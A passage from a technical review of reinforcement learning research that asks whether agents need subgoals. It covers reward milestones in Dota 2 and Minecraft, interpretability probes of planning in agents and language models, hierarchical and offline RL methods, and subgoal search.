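OpenAI tested how much the extra rewards mattered by removing them. In a simpler, one-on-one version of the game, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing took about ten times as long to train as one with the extra rewards. It reached the level of semi-professional players, below OpenAI's best agent for that version. Berner and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment without the extra rewards in the full five-a-side game. They used a discount factor of 0.99996, so at the first move a win 45 minutes away still counted for more than 40 per cent of its full value. This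 agent learned far more slowly than one with the usual rewards, but it reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners was rated about 100, and the agent that beat the world champions was rated 254.

The result surprised the researchers, and it is the best evidence from Dota 2 for the direct approach. An agent learned something about a game of 20,000 steps from wins and losses alone. Nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it does not show that wins and losses would have been enough to beat OG. The agent's weaknesses also fit the way learning spreads backward from the final result to earlier moves. From watching its games, the researchers thought it played less effectively in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

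AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had a different kind of human help. It learned to imitate human games before improving through play. According to Berner and colleagues, its designers also gave it statistics from human games during training to handle decisions such as the order in which to construct buildings. Imitation alone supplies no subgoals, because a learner can copy a move without having an aim. But a building order does supply them, because it lists the intermediate results a player should bring about, in sequence. OpenAI Five's scripts for buying items supplied subgoals in much the same way.

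In Minecraft the intermediate rewards are easier to see. A player who wants a diamond has to collect wood, make tools from it, mine stone and iron with better and better tools, and then dig deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds without learning from human games or training on gradually harder tasks. It learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 16 steps, with a value function to estimate the rewards beyond them. It acts using the policy alone, without looking ahead.

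The agent was flat, but it was rewarded for intermediate steps as well as for the diamond. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, lists twelve milestones, each worth one point the first time the agent reached it in an episode. The first is a log and the last is the diamond. The others are wooden, stone and iron pickaxes and the materials and equipment needed to make them. The agent also received the largest quantity of each item it had held so far, which showed which milestones it had already reached. The researchers also made blocks break faster. At normal speed, an untrained agent would have to choose the same one of 25 actions about 400 times in a row to break a block of wood, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

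DreamerV3 used a discount factor of 0.997, which at 20 steps a second gives a half-life of less than 12 seconds. At the start, a diamond 24,000 steps away would count for less than 10⁻³¹ of its value, far too little to guide the agent. Twelve rewards spread evenly over the same stretch would be 2,000 steps apart, and the next one would always count for at least about 0.25 per cent of its value, which is small but enough for an agent to learn from.

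The task was still hard even with rewards for milestones. Three other flat learners received the same rewards, and none of them found a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one during training, but by the end they succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of episodes. The milestones made learning possible, and DreamerV3 added a better way of learning from them.

During training, such rewards serve much the same purpose as subgoals. People pick intermediate results that lead toward the final goal, and the agent learns to bring them about. But the finished agent has one policy and one value function, and no part of it has to select "iron pickaxe" as the next target and hand it to a lower level. It may pass up a tower if it expects to gain more elsewhere. OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 are therefore good evidence that a capable agent can do without a separate level for subgoals, but they give little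 reason to think that its designers can train it without subgoals.

The two lists also differ in how much they assume about good play. In Minecraft, the rules require an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, so a reward for the pickaxe is very unlikely to mislead the agent. In Dota 2, the values given to towers and gold are human judgements, and Berner and colleagues thought these had probably influenced the system's style.

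The length of its games is only part of the reason AlphaZero needed no such list. When a program plays Go against itself, even at random, every game ends with a winner and a loser, so it has results to learn from at the start. Its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the games close enough to be instructive. An agent that presses keys at random in Minecraft will almost never find a diamond, and if the diamond were its only reward, it would have nothing to learn from.

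## The case that subgoals form inside trained agents

Even a flat agent such as OpenAI Five may form subgoals, because training strengthens whatever helps an agent earn reward. The network may learn to work out which tower to attack before choosing which way to walk, if doing so helps it earn reward.

To find out, researchers study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read something from them, such as where a chess piece will move two turns later. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

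score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ,

where h is the list of activations and the weights wₖ and bₖ come from training on examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's reading. An *intervention* changes the activations while the network runs, and the experimenter watches whether its behaviour changes to match.

Only an intervention can show that the network uses the information a probe reads. A mechanic can predict from a car's fuel gauge roughly when the driver will next buy petrol, even if the driver ignores the gauge and fills up every Friday. Moving the needle to "empty" would show whether the driver relies on it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of its future outputs, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

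A probe may also compute the answer itself from raw information still in the activations. Experimenters check for this by training the same probe on the network's input, or on the activations of a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does much worse in these tests, the trained network has done most of the computation.

### What OpenAI Five's memory contained

In 2019, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to read the memory of each hero's network. These decoders had no influence on the agent's own training. For an event such as the fall of an enemy tower, the decoder's target at time t was

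yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1 − 1/900, the target is about 0.61 a minute before the tower falls and rises to 1 as the moment approaches.

The decoders could identify the team's objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they did better on later versions of the agent. In the first game against OG, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

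Raiman and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent planned toward subgoals. But their decoders could also predict when the enemy would destroy one of the team's own buildings and detect when a hero was in danger of dying. The agent was not aiming at those events, so its memory contained forecasts, and the readings about enemy towers could be forecasts too. The value function used the same memory, and destroying a tower brought a reward, so even a flat agent with a good value function would need some information about which towers were likely to fall.

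Raiman and colleagues did not intervene on the memory, but doing so could help to show whether its content is an aim or a forecast. Suppose an experimenter changes the memory so that the decoder reads "the top tower will fall within a minute". If this is an aim, the heroes should set off for the top tower and look for another route if their usual one is blocked. If it is a forecast, they might go elsewhere because the tower already seems almost certain to fall. A change in behaviour would suggest an aim only if the heroes acted to bring about the decoded outcome, because agents act on forecasts too. For example, a hero whose memory contains a forecast of its own death should run away.

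### Rerouting an agent in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent has no explicit world model or search procedure, but its network runs three rounds of computation before each action. It learned from 250 million steps of play.

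Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent might plan square by square. For each square of the grid, they trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and another to predict whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each prediction used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer of the network. The probes did far better than ones trained on the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into paths that led boxes to targets.

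The paths also changed as the network computed, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network replaced an obvious but impossible route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the readings predicted its later actions better. During training, the agent became able to solve extra levels after such a pause around the time the readings appeared. An agent that only recognised familiar patterns would be less likely to benefit from waiting.

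To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's own weights to the activations for a square,

h ← h + wₖ,

which pushes the network toward the content that the probe reads as k. They marked the squares of the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the direction that led along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

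In the network's last layer, this worked in 98.8 per cent of attempts when the route was the agent's own path and in 80.6 per cent when it was the path of a box. Random changes of similar size worked in 27.8 per cent of attempts for the agent's path and 4.1 per cent for the box's. The 27.8 per cent is high because, in a level with only two routes, almost any change that puts the agent off one may send it down the other. The box experiment is therefore more convincing, although its gap was smaller in the first layer, where this worked in 56.2 per cent of attempts and random changes worked in 31.5 per cent.

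The agent in these experiments did what the altered content described and worked out most of the remaining steps itself, as one would expect if that content were an aim. It learned from reward, so it had no planner to copy. But the plan that the probes decoded consists of many small steps, and the closest thing in it to a subgoal is the choice of a target for each box, which the network sometimes revised. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a differently built Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

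### A future move in Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. The paper tests whether the network plays this well from general patterns alone or also computes what will happen later in the game.

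In one of their test puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network handles each square separately, so the researchers could look for information about the rook's move in the activations for h4. Using a technique called *activation patching*, they ran the network on a slightly altered position with a different best move, copied the h4 activations from that run into the run on the original puzzle, and measured how much less probable the knight move became.

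Across the puzzles, copying the activations for the square of the third move, at the tenth of 15 layers, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. (Log odds are the logarithm of the probability of a move divided by the probability of all the others.) Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

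The researchers also found a single connection that often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Removing this connection, one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

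The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the present one. It is less clear whether the later move is a subgoal. Leela's network may evaluate the knight move by what follows without making any later position a target, much as AlphaZero's tree search does. Most of these interventions damaged information about the third move. A more telling test would insert information about a different third move and check whether the network became more likely to choose a first move that prepared for it.

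The puzzles were also far from typical. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the full set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Training may also have made the network more likely to look ahead, since it learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela.

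The original network also receives past positions, which would make altered puzzles harder to construct. Jenner and colleagues therefore used a version that receives only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up study, used the same version and describes its performance as equivalent to the original's.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

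A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To write the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyme first and write toward it, or it could start without a rhyme in mind and look for one at the end, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls improvisation.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found activations representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted activations for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it did not rhyme.

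The suppression experiment comes close to distinguishing an aim from a forecast, because when the last word changed from "rabbit" to "habit", the words leading up to it changed to fit. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outsiders cannot check.

Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ight", and subtracted the average for lines ending in another. They then added one and a half times this difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme of the second line. Without steering, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above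 bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the models to complete what was left. Even without the first line to rhyme with, the models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models, even in ones with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

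Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write suitable words beforehand (backward planning). In their simplest test, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the activations for words such as "accountant" made the models that had succeeded less likely to write "an", and strengthening those activations in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

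In couplets, the larger Qwen models planned forward but showed little backward planning. Steering often changed the rhyme, but the new words before it did not make that rhyme any more likely than the old ones had. This seems to contradict the findings of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen models, but the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model when it chose the last word, and the steering may have been strong enough to produce the rhyme after almost any line.

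The rhymes also provide a good example of information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of open models. In the largest model of each, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but in every other model it had almost no effect. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, and changing the activations for that word did change the rhyme. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that all three had a plan at the line break. (The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63 per cent is a rough figure.)

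Even where the model does plan, it plans only a short distance ahead. The rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. In a couplet, a particular kind of word has to appear in a known place, which isn't true of most writing.

### Subgoals that an agent can be steered by

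In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals that last many steps and then tried to use them. An *autoregressive* model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, as a language model does with words. A *temporal abstraction* is an action that extends over many steps, such as an option.

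In their tasks, an agent had to visit coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. One version took place on a grid, and in the other the agent controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents. The recordings did not include rewards or labels showing which colour an expert was heading for. Probes could still decode the current subgoal from the grid network, and they became more accurate as the expert's movements revealed more about where it was going.

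So far this could be a forecast, because a network that predicts someone else's movements needs to guess where that person is going. The researchers therefore trained a separate controller for each subgoal, a matrix U that changes the activations h in the middle of the network:

h ← h + Uh.

When the researchers switched on one controller, the network's actions took the agent to the corresponding place. By switching controllers on in the right order, they got agents to complete sequences that were new and longer than any in the recordings, with high success rates. So what the network had learned in order to predict the experts' destinations could also direct its own behaviour.

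They then removed the labels and trained a second network, called a metacontroller, on the recordings. It learned to produce controllers and to decide when to replace one with the next. The recordings did not mark where one subgoal ended and another began, but the metacontroller's switches lined up almost perfectly with the true changes. This worked only when the original network was fully trained and held fixed. When the two networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, so the useful division into subgoals seems to have come from what the original network had already learned.

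The experiment is less informative about whether subgoals would form without examples to copy. The experts moved from one coloured place to the next, so representing those places would help a network imitate them. A similar doubt applies to language models, because they learn from verse whose writers may have chosen their rhymes in advance.

The last test gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The pretrained network, sampling actions from its own predictions, succeeded about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those actions failed because a million episodes would contain about one success to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a new policy to choose among controllers, keeping each one until the metacontroller signalled a change. This method, which they call *internal RL*, reached a high success rate on both the grid and the robot within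 a million episodes, while all the other methods failed. One of those methods also chose controllers but had to pick a new one at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start but did not learn from its successes, which suggests that keeping a subgoal for many steps made it easier to tell which choices had earned the reward.

Steering by the learned subgoals therefore helped a great deal, in tasks that the researchers had built out of subgoals. The pretrained network already represented the subgoals without anyone supplying them by hand, but ordinary reinforcement learning did not lead it to combine them in new orders. The agent that succeeded had a second level, which the researchers had to build, that chose among the subgoals.

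## What subgoals contribute when an agent learns

A level that chooses among subgoals, like the one Kobayashi and colleagues added, might help an agent collect more useful experience, learn more easily from the same experience, or choose better actions once trained. Only the last benefit would require the trained agent to keep choosing subgoals.

### Learning from a hierarchical agent's experience

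Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these benefits in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The ant has to walk round a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, push an obstacle aside to reach its target in AntPush, and push a small block to a target in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. The best hierarchical agent had a high level that picked a new position for the ant every ten steps and a low level that moved the joints toward it. This agent did well on these tasks within 10 million training steps, while flat agents made hardly any progress.

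The researchers tested four possible reasons that subgoals help an agent learn. Two concern duration. Each high-level choice lasts ten steps, so training passes credit for a reward back through fewer choices, and random exploration covers more ground. For example, an agent that steps left or right at random is typically about 10 steps from its start after 100 steps, but about 32 steps away if it keeps each random direction for ten steps. The other two reasons concern what the high-level choices represent. Values may be easier to learn for positions on a map than for forces on joints, and trying random positions may be more useful than trying random joint movements.

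The original agent used an interval of ten steps for both training and exploration. Nachum and colleagues varied the interval separately for each. Training the high level on stretches of more than one step helped, especially in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening the stretches further brought no consistent gain. During exploration, keeping each high-level choice for longer tended to help on every task except AntMaze. But an agent that picked a new target position at every step still made some progress, unlike the flat agents, so duration could not explain the whole gap.

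They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, drawing 70 per cent of its training examples from its own experience and 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's. If choosing positions made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have fallen behind. It nearly matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and did slightly worse in AntMaze.

To do this, the shadow agent needed *n-step returns*. A one-step update, like the one in the twelve-step problem, relies on the estimated value of the very next state. An n-step return adds up n recorded rewards first:

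r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ),

where sₙ is the state n steps later. No subgoal appears in it. Three steps worked best for the shadow agent. But a flat agent with n-step returns and only its own experience still got nowhere, so the hierarchical agent's experience made the main difference.

Nachum and colleagues tested two ways for a flat agent to collect such experience by itself. In the first, one network learned to reach randomly chosen positions, another learned to earn the task's reward, and the agent switched between them at random. In the second, five networks all learned to earn the reward, and the agent alternated among them. Each scheme matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and they concluded that hierarchy had helped mostly through exploration.

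The scheme with random positions still used intermediate targets for practice, so its success is evidence only against the need for a level that picks good targets. The shadow experiment does not fully separate exploration from training. The hierarchical agent's experience contained actions that its subgoals had already helped to select, and learning is easier with better actions to imitate or evaluate. The study also did not test whether subgoals help an agent transfer its skills to new tasks, which the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) lists among the main benefits of hierarchy.

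More recent and much larger experiments partly support the conclusion. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained a hierarchical agent on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and also traced its advantage to exploration rather than long-term reasoning. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that a hierarchical agent did no better than flat ones when it learned from the task's reward alone. Flat agents with extra rewards for useful behaviour also got stuck. The best agent had both a hierarchy and suitable rewards for its options, so the content of the subgoals mattered as much as the hierarchy itself.

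Subgoals that are good for exploring may be bad for earning reward. In *Strict Subgoal Execution*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the high level credit only for subgoals that the low level reached. This taught the high level to avoid unreachable places, but it could also make the agent explore too little, so they added a separate policy for visiting unfamiliar areas.

### A billion recorded steps

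An agent in *offline* reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not explore, so if hierarchy helped only with exploration, it should bring no advantage there. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how far offline learning could go with more data in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, 1,000 times the usual amount. In one task, a humanoid robot has to cross a giant maze, and in another, a robot arm has to move eight cubes into place. The other two are versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours.

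Scripts produced the recordings by wandering through the maze, moving cubes or pressing buttons at random. The agent had to learn from these recordings how to reach any requested state. It received exact positions, so it did not also have to learn to interpret camera images.

None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. One method was also tested with networks 35 times larger (591 million parameters), which took eight days to train. It did somewhat better on some tasks but still could not solve the ones with cubes. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, using recordings from the same scripts, so the recordings probably did not cause the failures.

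Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks was the cause and isolated it in an artificial problem, the combination lock. The lock has a row of states and two buttons. In each state, one button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the end, so it has to learn the right button for every state. The recordings covered all states and buttons equally, so the agent didn't need to explore.

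Researchers compared a learner that used one-step updates with one that used 64-step returns. Both fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning did little to fix this.

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact account of how such errors add up. Without a discount, the error of a single update at step t is

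eₜ = V(sₜ) − [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)],

where rₜ is the reward for that step. Along a fixed path with a known final value, the total error at the start is the sum of all these errors, e₀ + e₁ + e₂ and so on to the end. Suppose each one is 0.1 points. If they all lean the same way, a lock with 4,096 states has an error of about 410 points at the start. If their signs are random, they partly cancel, and the typical error is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 points. Returns of 64 steps leave only 64 updates in the chain. With errors of the same size, the totals fall to 6.4 and 0.8 points.

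Accumulated error is probably only part of the explanation. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test, the one-step learner's error grew about a thousandfold between locks of 512 and 4,096 states. The chain was only eight times longer, so the error at each step must have grown too.

### What n-step returns can and cannot replace

An n-step return has its own weakness, because it includes whatever the recorded agent did next. An agent at state 400 of a 512-state lock is about 110 steps from the end. If the recording contains a wrong button 20 steps later, the agent goes back to the start, and the distance implied by the return is about 530 steps. Xu and colleagues replaced small fractions of the recorded actions with wrong ones, and even the smallest, 0.2 per cent, ruined the 64-step learner.

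Their remedy decides for each recorded action whether to continue the return through it. The method trains a policy to imitate the recordings and samples a few alternative actions from that policy. It continues the return only if the value function rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative. Otherwise it stops and uses the estimated value of the state. At every horizon in the combination lock, this gave smaller errors than either fixed length.

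On six groups of robot tasks, the method averaged a 74 per cent success rate, compared with 49 per cent for ordinary eight-step returns. Yet 77 per cent of its returns were one step long and none exceeded six steps, so choosing which returns to extend mattered more than making them long. The method used no subgoals, but Xu and colleagues did not compare it with a hierarchical agent, and they proposed applying it to subgoals in future. Other flat methods shorten the chain by treating several actions as one decision, as *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) does with a learned world model.

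All these methods address the *value horizon*, the number of updates between a state and the result that determines its value. Park and colleagues also identified a *policy horizon*. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which action suits each combination of state and goal. In a maze, whether to turn left to reach a distant room may depend on every wall in between. If a high level chooses a nearby doorway, the low level has to learn only how to walk there.

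Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It cuts the recordings into stretches of n steps and treats the state at the end of each as a subgoal. A high-level network learns to propose subgoals like those in the recordings, given the present state and the final goal. A low-level network learns to imitate the actions that led to a given subgoal. A value function Q(s, w, g), trained with n-step returns as targets, then learns how good it is to go from state s through subgoal w to goal g.

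Before every action, the agent samples several subgoals from the high-level network and keeps the one with the highest value, so it doesn't commit to a subgoal for longer than one action. The low-level network then outputs an action toward that subgoal. In a variant called double SHARSA, the agent also samples several low-level actions and uses a second value function to choose among them.

The comparisons suggest that the two horizons are separate problems. Adding n-step returns to a flat method, with the same networks and training objective, greatly improved its results on many tasks. Adding a high-level policy to plain imitation improved results on a different set of tasks. Only methods with a hierarchical policy made real progress with the cubes. Only SHARSA and its double variant made progress on all four tasks, and neither mastered all four.

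### Why a nearby subgoal gives a clearer signal

Flat agents have trouble with distant goals partly because one good step changes the expected return so little. If the only reward is 1 on arrival and nothing is left to chance, a state d steps from the goal has the value γᵈ. With γ = 0.99, one step of progress toward a goal 500 steps away raises the value by

0.99⁴⁹⁹ − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00007.

For a subgoal 25 steps away, the increase is

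0.99²⁴ − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.008,

or more than 100 times as much. Raising the discount factor helps only up to a point. The increase from 500 steps away is largest with γ = 0.998, and even then it is only about 0.0007.

The value function has to be accurate enough to capture such differences. Suppose its estimates have independent random errors of about 0.001. An agent choosing between a step toward the distant goal and a step away from it then chooses wrongly about 46 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. With the subgoal, it almost never chooses wrongly. The agent also has to choose the subgoal, but this is easier because the options differ more in value. Between a place 25 steps nearer the goal and one 25 steps further away, it chooses wrongly about 1 per cent of the time.

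The effect does not depend on discounting. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent on a line whose value function counts the steps to the goal, with random errors proportional to the distance. If T is the distance and σ the relative size of the errors, a flat agent steps the wrong way with probability

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

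where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 500 steps and errors of 1 per cent, this is about 39 per cent. With a subgoal 25 steps away, the chance of a mistake at either level is less than one in a million. Both calculations assume that the errors of neighbouring states are independent. A neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states, and these partly cancel when the agent compares two steps, so a real flat agent may do better than the formula predicts.

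### Subgoals in training and a flat policy in use

In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) asked whether a clearer signal explained why hierarchical agents did better offline. They started from HIQL, which learns one value function with one-step updates and then uses it to train a high-level and a low-level policy. In a large ant maze, HIQL succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for a flat policy trained on the same kind of value function. The recordings were fixed and HIQL's values did not use n-step returns, so neither of the benefits Nachum and colleagues had found could explain the gap.

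Zhou and Kao then trained a flat policy by scoring each recorded action on the progress it made toward a subgoal from a high-level policy. It reached 55 per cent, so the clearer signal accounted for about half of the gap.

They traced much of the rest to the recorded actions. A robot that wanders through a maze for 500 steps rarely takes a good route to where it ends up, but a 25-step stretch of its path is often fairly direct. HIQL's low level learned from such short stretches, with subgoals the robot had actually reached. The flat policy's subgoals came from the high-level policy, and the recorded actions were much less suitable for reaching them.

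Their own method, SAW, uses short stretches to train a flat policy. It first learns a value function and a policy for nearby goals. It then trains the final policy, which receives only the present state and the distant goal, to act as the short-range policy would act toward a subgoal w from the same recording. Each subgoal gets the weight

exp(β[V(w, g) − V(s, g)]),

where β is a constant, so the training favours subgoals that bring the agent nearer to the goal g. A further term rewards good single actions directly. The finished agent needs neither the short-range policy nor any subgoals.

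Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 sets of recordings from mazes and robot-arm tasks. It had a higher success rate than HIQL on 14 and was at most three percentage points behind on the other six. In the giant humanoid maze, SAW reached 35 per cent and HIQL 12. In a giant maze that the ant could see only through camera images, SAW reached just 10 per cent, while a flat method without subgoals reached 47. Zhou and Kao noticed that their value function had become unstable during training there, and subgoals that depend on poor values are of little use.

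Subgoals can also help with the values alone. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, estimate the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its two parts:

V(s, g) ← max over w of [ V(s, w) · V(w, g) ].

If the midpoints are ideal, each round doubles the length of the known routes, so 12 rounds are enough for a route of 4,096 steps. The method takes its subgoals only from within a recording and trains a flat policy. On three of the four tasks with a billion recorded steps, it succeeded in 79, 97 and 51 per cent of attempts, compared with 3, 19 and 13 per cent for one-step updates. It did about as well as the best n-step returns, without anyone having to choose n for each task. Park, Oberai and colleagues left out the cubes because no flat policy had made real progress with them.

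### Does the finished agent still need them?

These methods use subgoals at different stages:

| Method | In learning values | In training the policy | In acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat learner with n-step returns | No | No | No |
| Transitive RL | Yes | No | No |
| SAW | No | Yes | No |
| HIQL | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some recent results favour continuing to use subgoals. *HorizonFlow* (2026) describes a planner for nine navigation tasks that first plans a route of subgoals and then generates actions. Average success fell substantially when the designers replaced the action generator with a simple imitation policy, and fell further when they removed the route. But the version without the route was also trained to aim directly at the final goal, so the comparison does not show whether subgoals helped during training, while acting, or both.

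Subgoals can also make a finished agent worse. According to *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), the low level in most hierarchical agents follows even a wrong subgoal because it does not know the final goal. *VaDar* (2026) points out that a correct subgoal can also mislead, because how an agent completes one stage may affect the next. For example, a robot that grips a cup in the quickest way may be unable to set it down on a shelf. VaDar therefore uses subgoals only in the value functions that train the policy, and these functions include the value of later subgoals. The finished policy acts without subgoals. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes the harm that committing to a subtask does while the agent acts from the harm it does to learning, and reports complementary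 gains from correcting each.

The cube tasks would be the best test of whether a finished agent needs subgoals, because flat policies have failed on them even when trained on a billion recorded steps. Researchers could train SHARSA and a flat policy with the same recordings, value function and amount of computation, using subgoals to train the flat policy as SAW does. If the flat policy did as well as SHARSA, subgoals would be needed only in training.

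If it failed, researchers could investigate why by recording SHARSA's successful attempts and training a flat network to imitate them. SHARSA chooses its subgoal again before every action, so its behaviour depends only on the present state and the final goal, and a flat policy could in principle copy it. If the network succeeded, that would mean a flat policy can represent the skill but current methods cannot learn it without a hierarchical teacher. If even large networks failed, choosing subgoals while acting would have a practical advantage of its own.

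A separate experiment could measure how much subgoals help with exploration. A flat agent and a hierarchical agent would each collect experience, and new agents of both kinds would then learn from each collection alone. The task would have to be easy enough for the flat agent to succeed occasionally. If both kinds of agent learned equally well from the hierarchical agent's collection and equally badly from the flat agent's, the advantage of subgoals would come from exploration. If the hierarchical agent learned more than the flat agent from the same collection, subgoals would also be helping it learn. Nachum and colleagues trained their flat agent on a mix of the two kinds of experience and never trained a hierarchical agent on a flat agent's experience.

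## What subgoals contribute when an agent searches ahead

An agent with a world model can plan its next action when it needs to act, instead of relying on a trained policy. It can search directly for primitive actions, or search for subgoals first. Which works better depends on how much computation the search takes and how far ahead the model's predictions stay accurate.

### Sampling and resampling

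Many recent planners for robots use the *cross-entropy method*. Suppose a robot has to push a block into the position shown in a photograph. A neural network turns the current camera picture and the goal picture into two lists of numbers, z₁ and z_g. The world model F predicts the list that would follow from any sequence of actions, and the planner looks for the sequence that minimises

‖F(a₁, …, a_h; z₁) − z_g‖,

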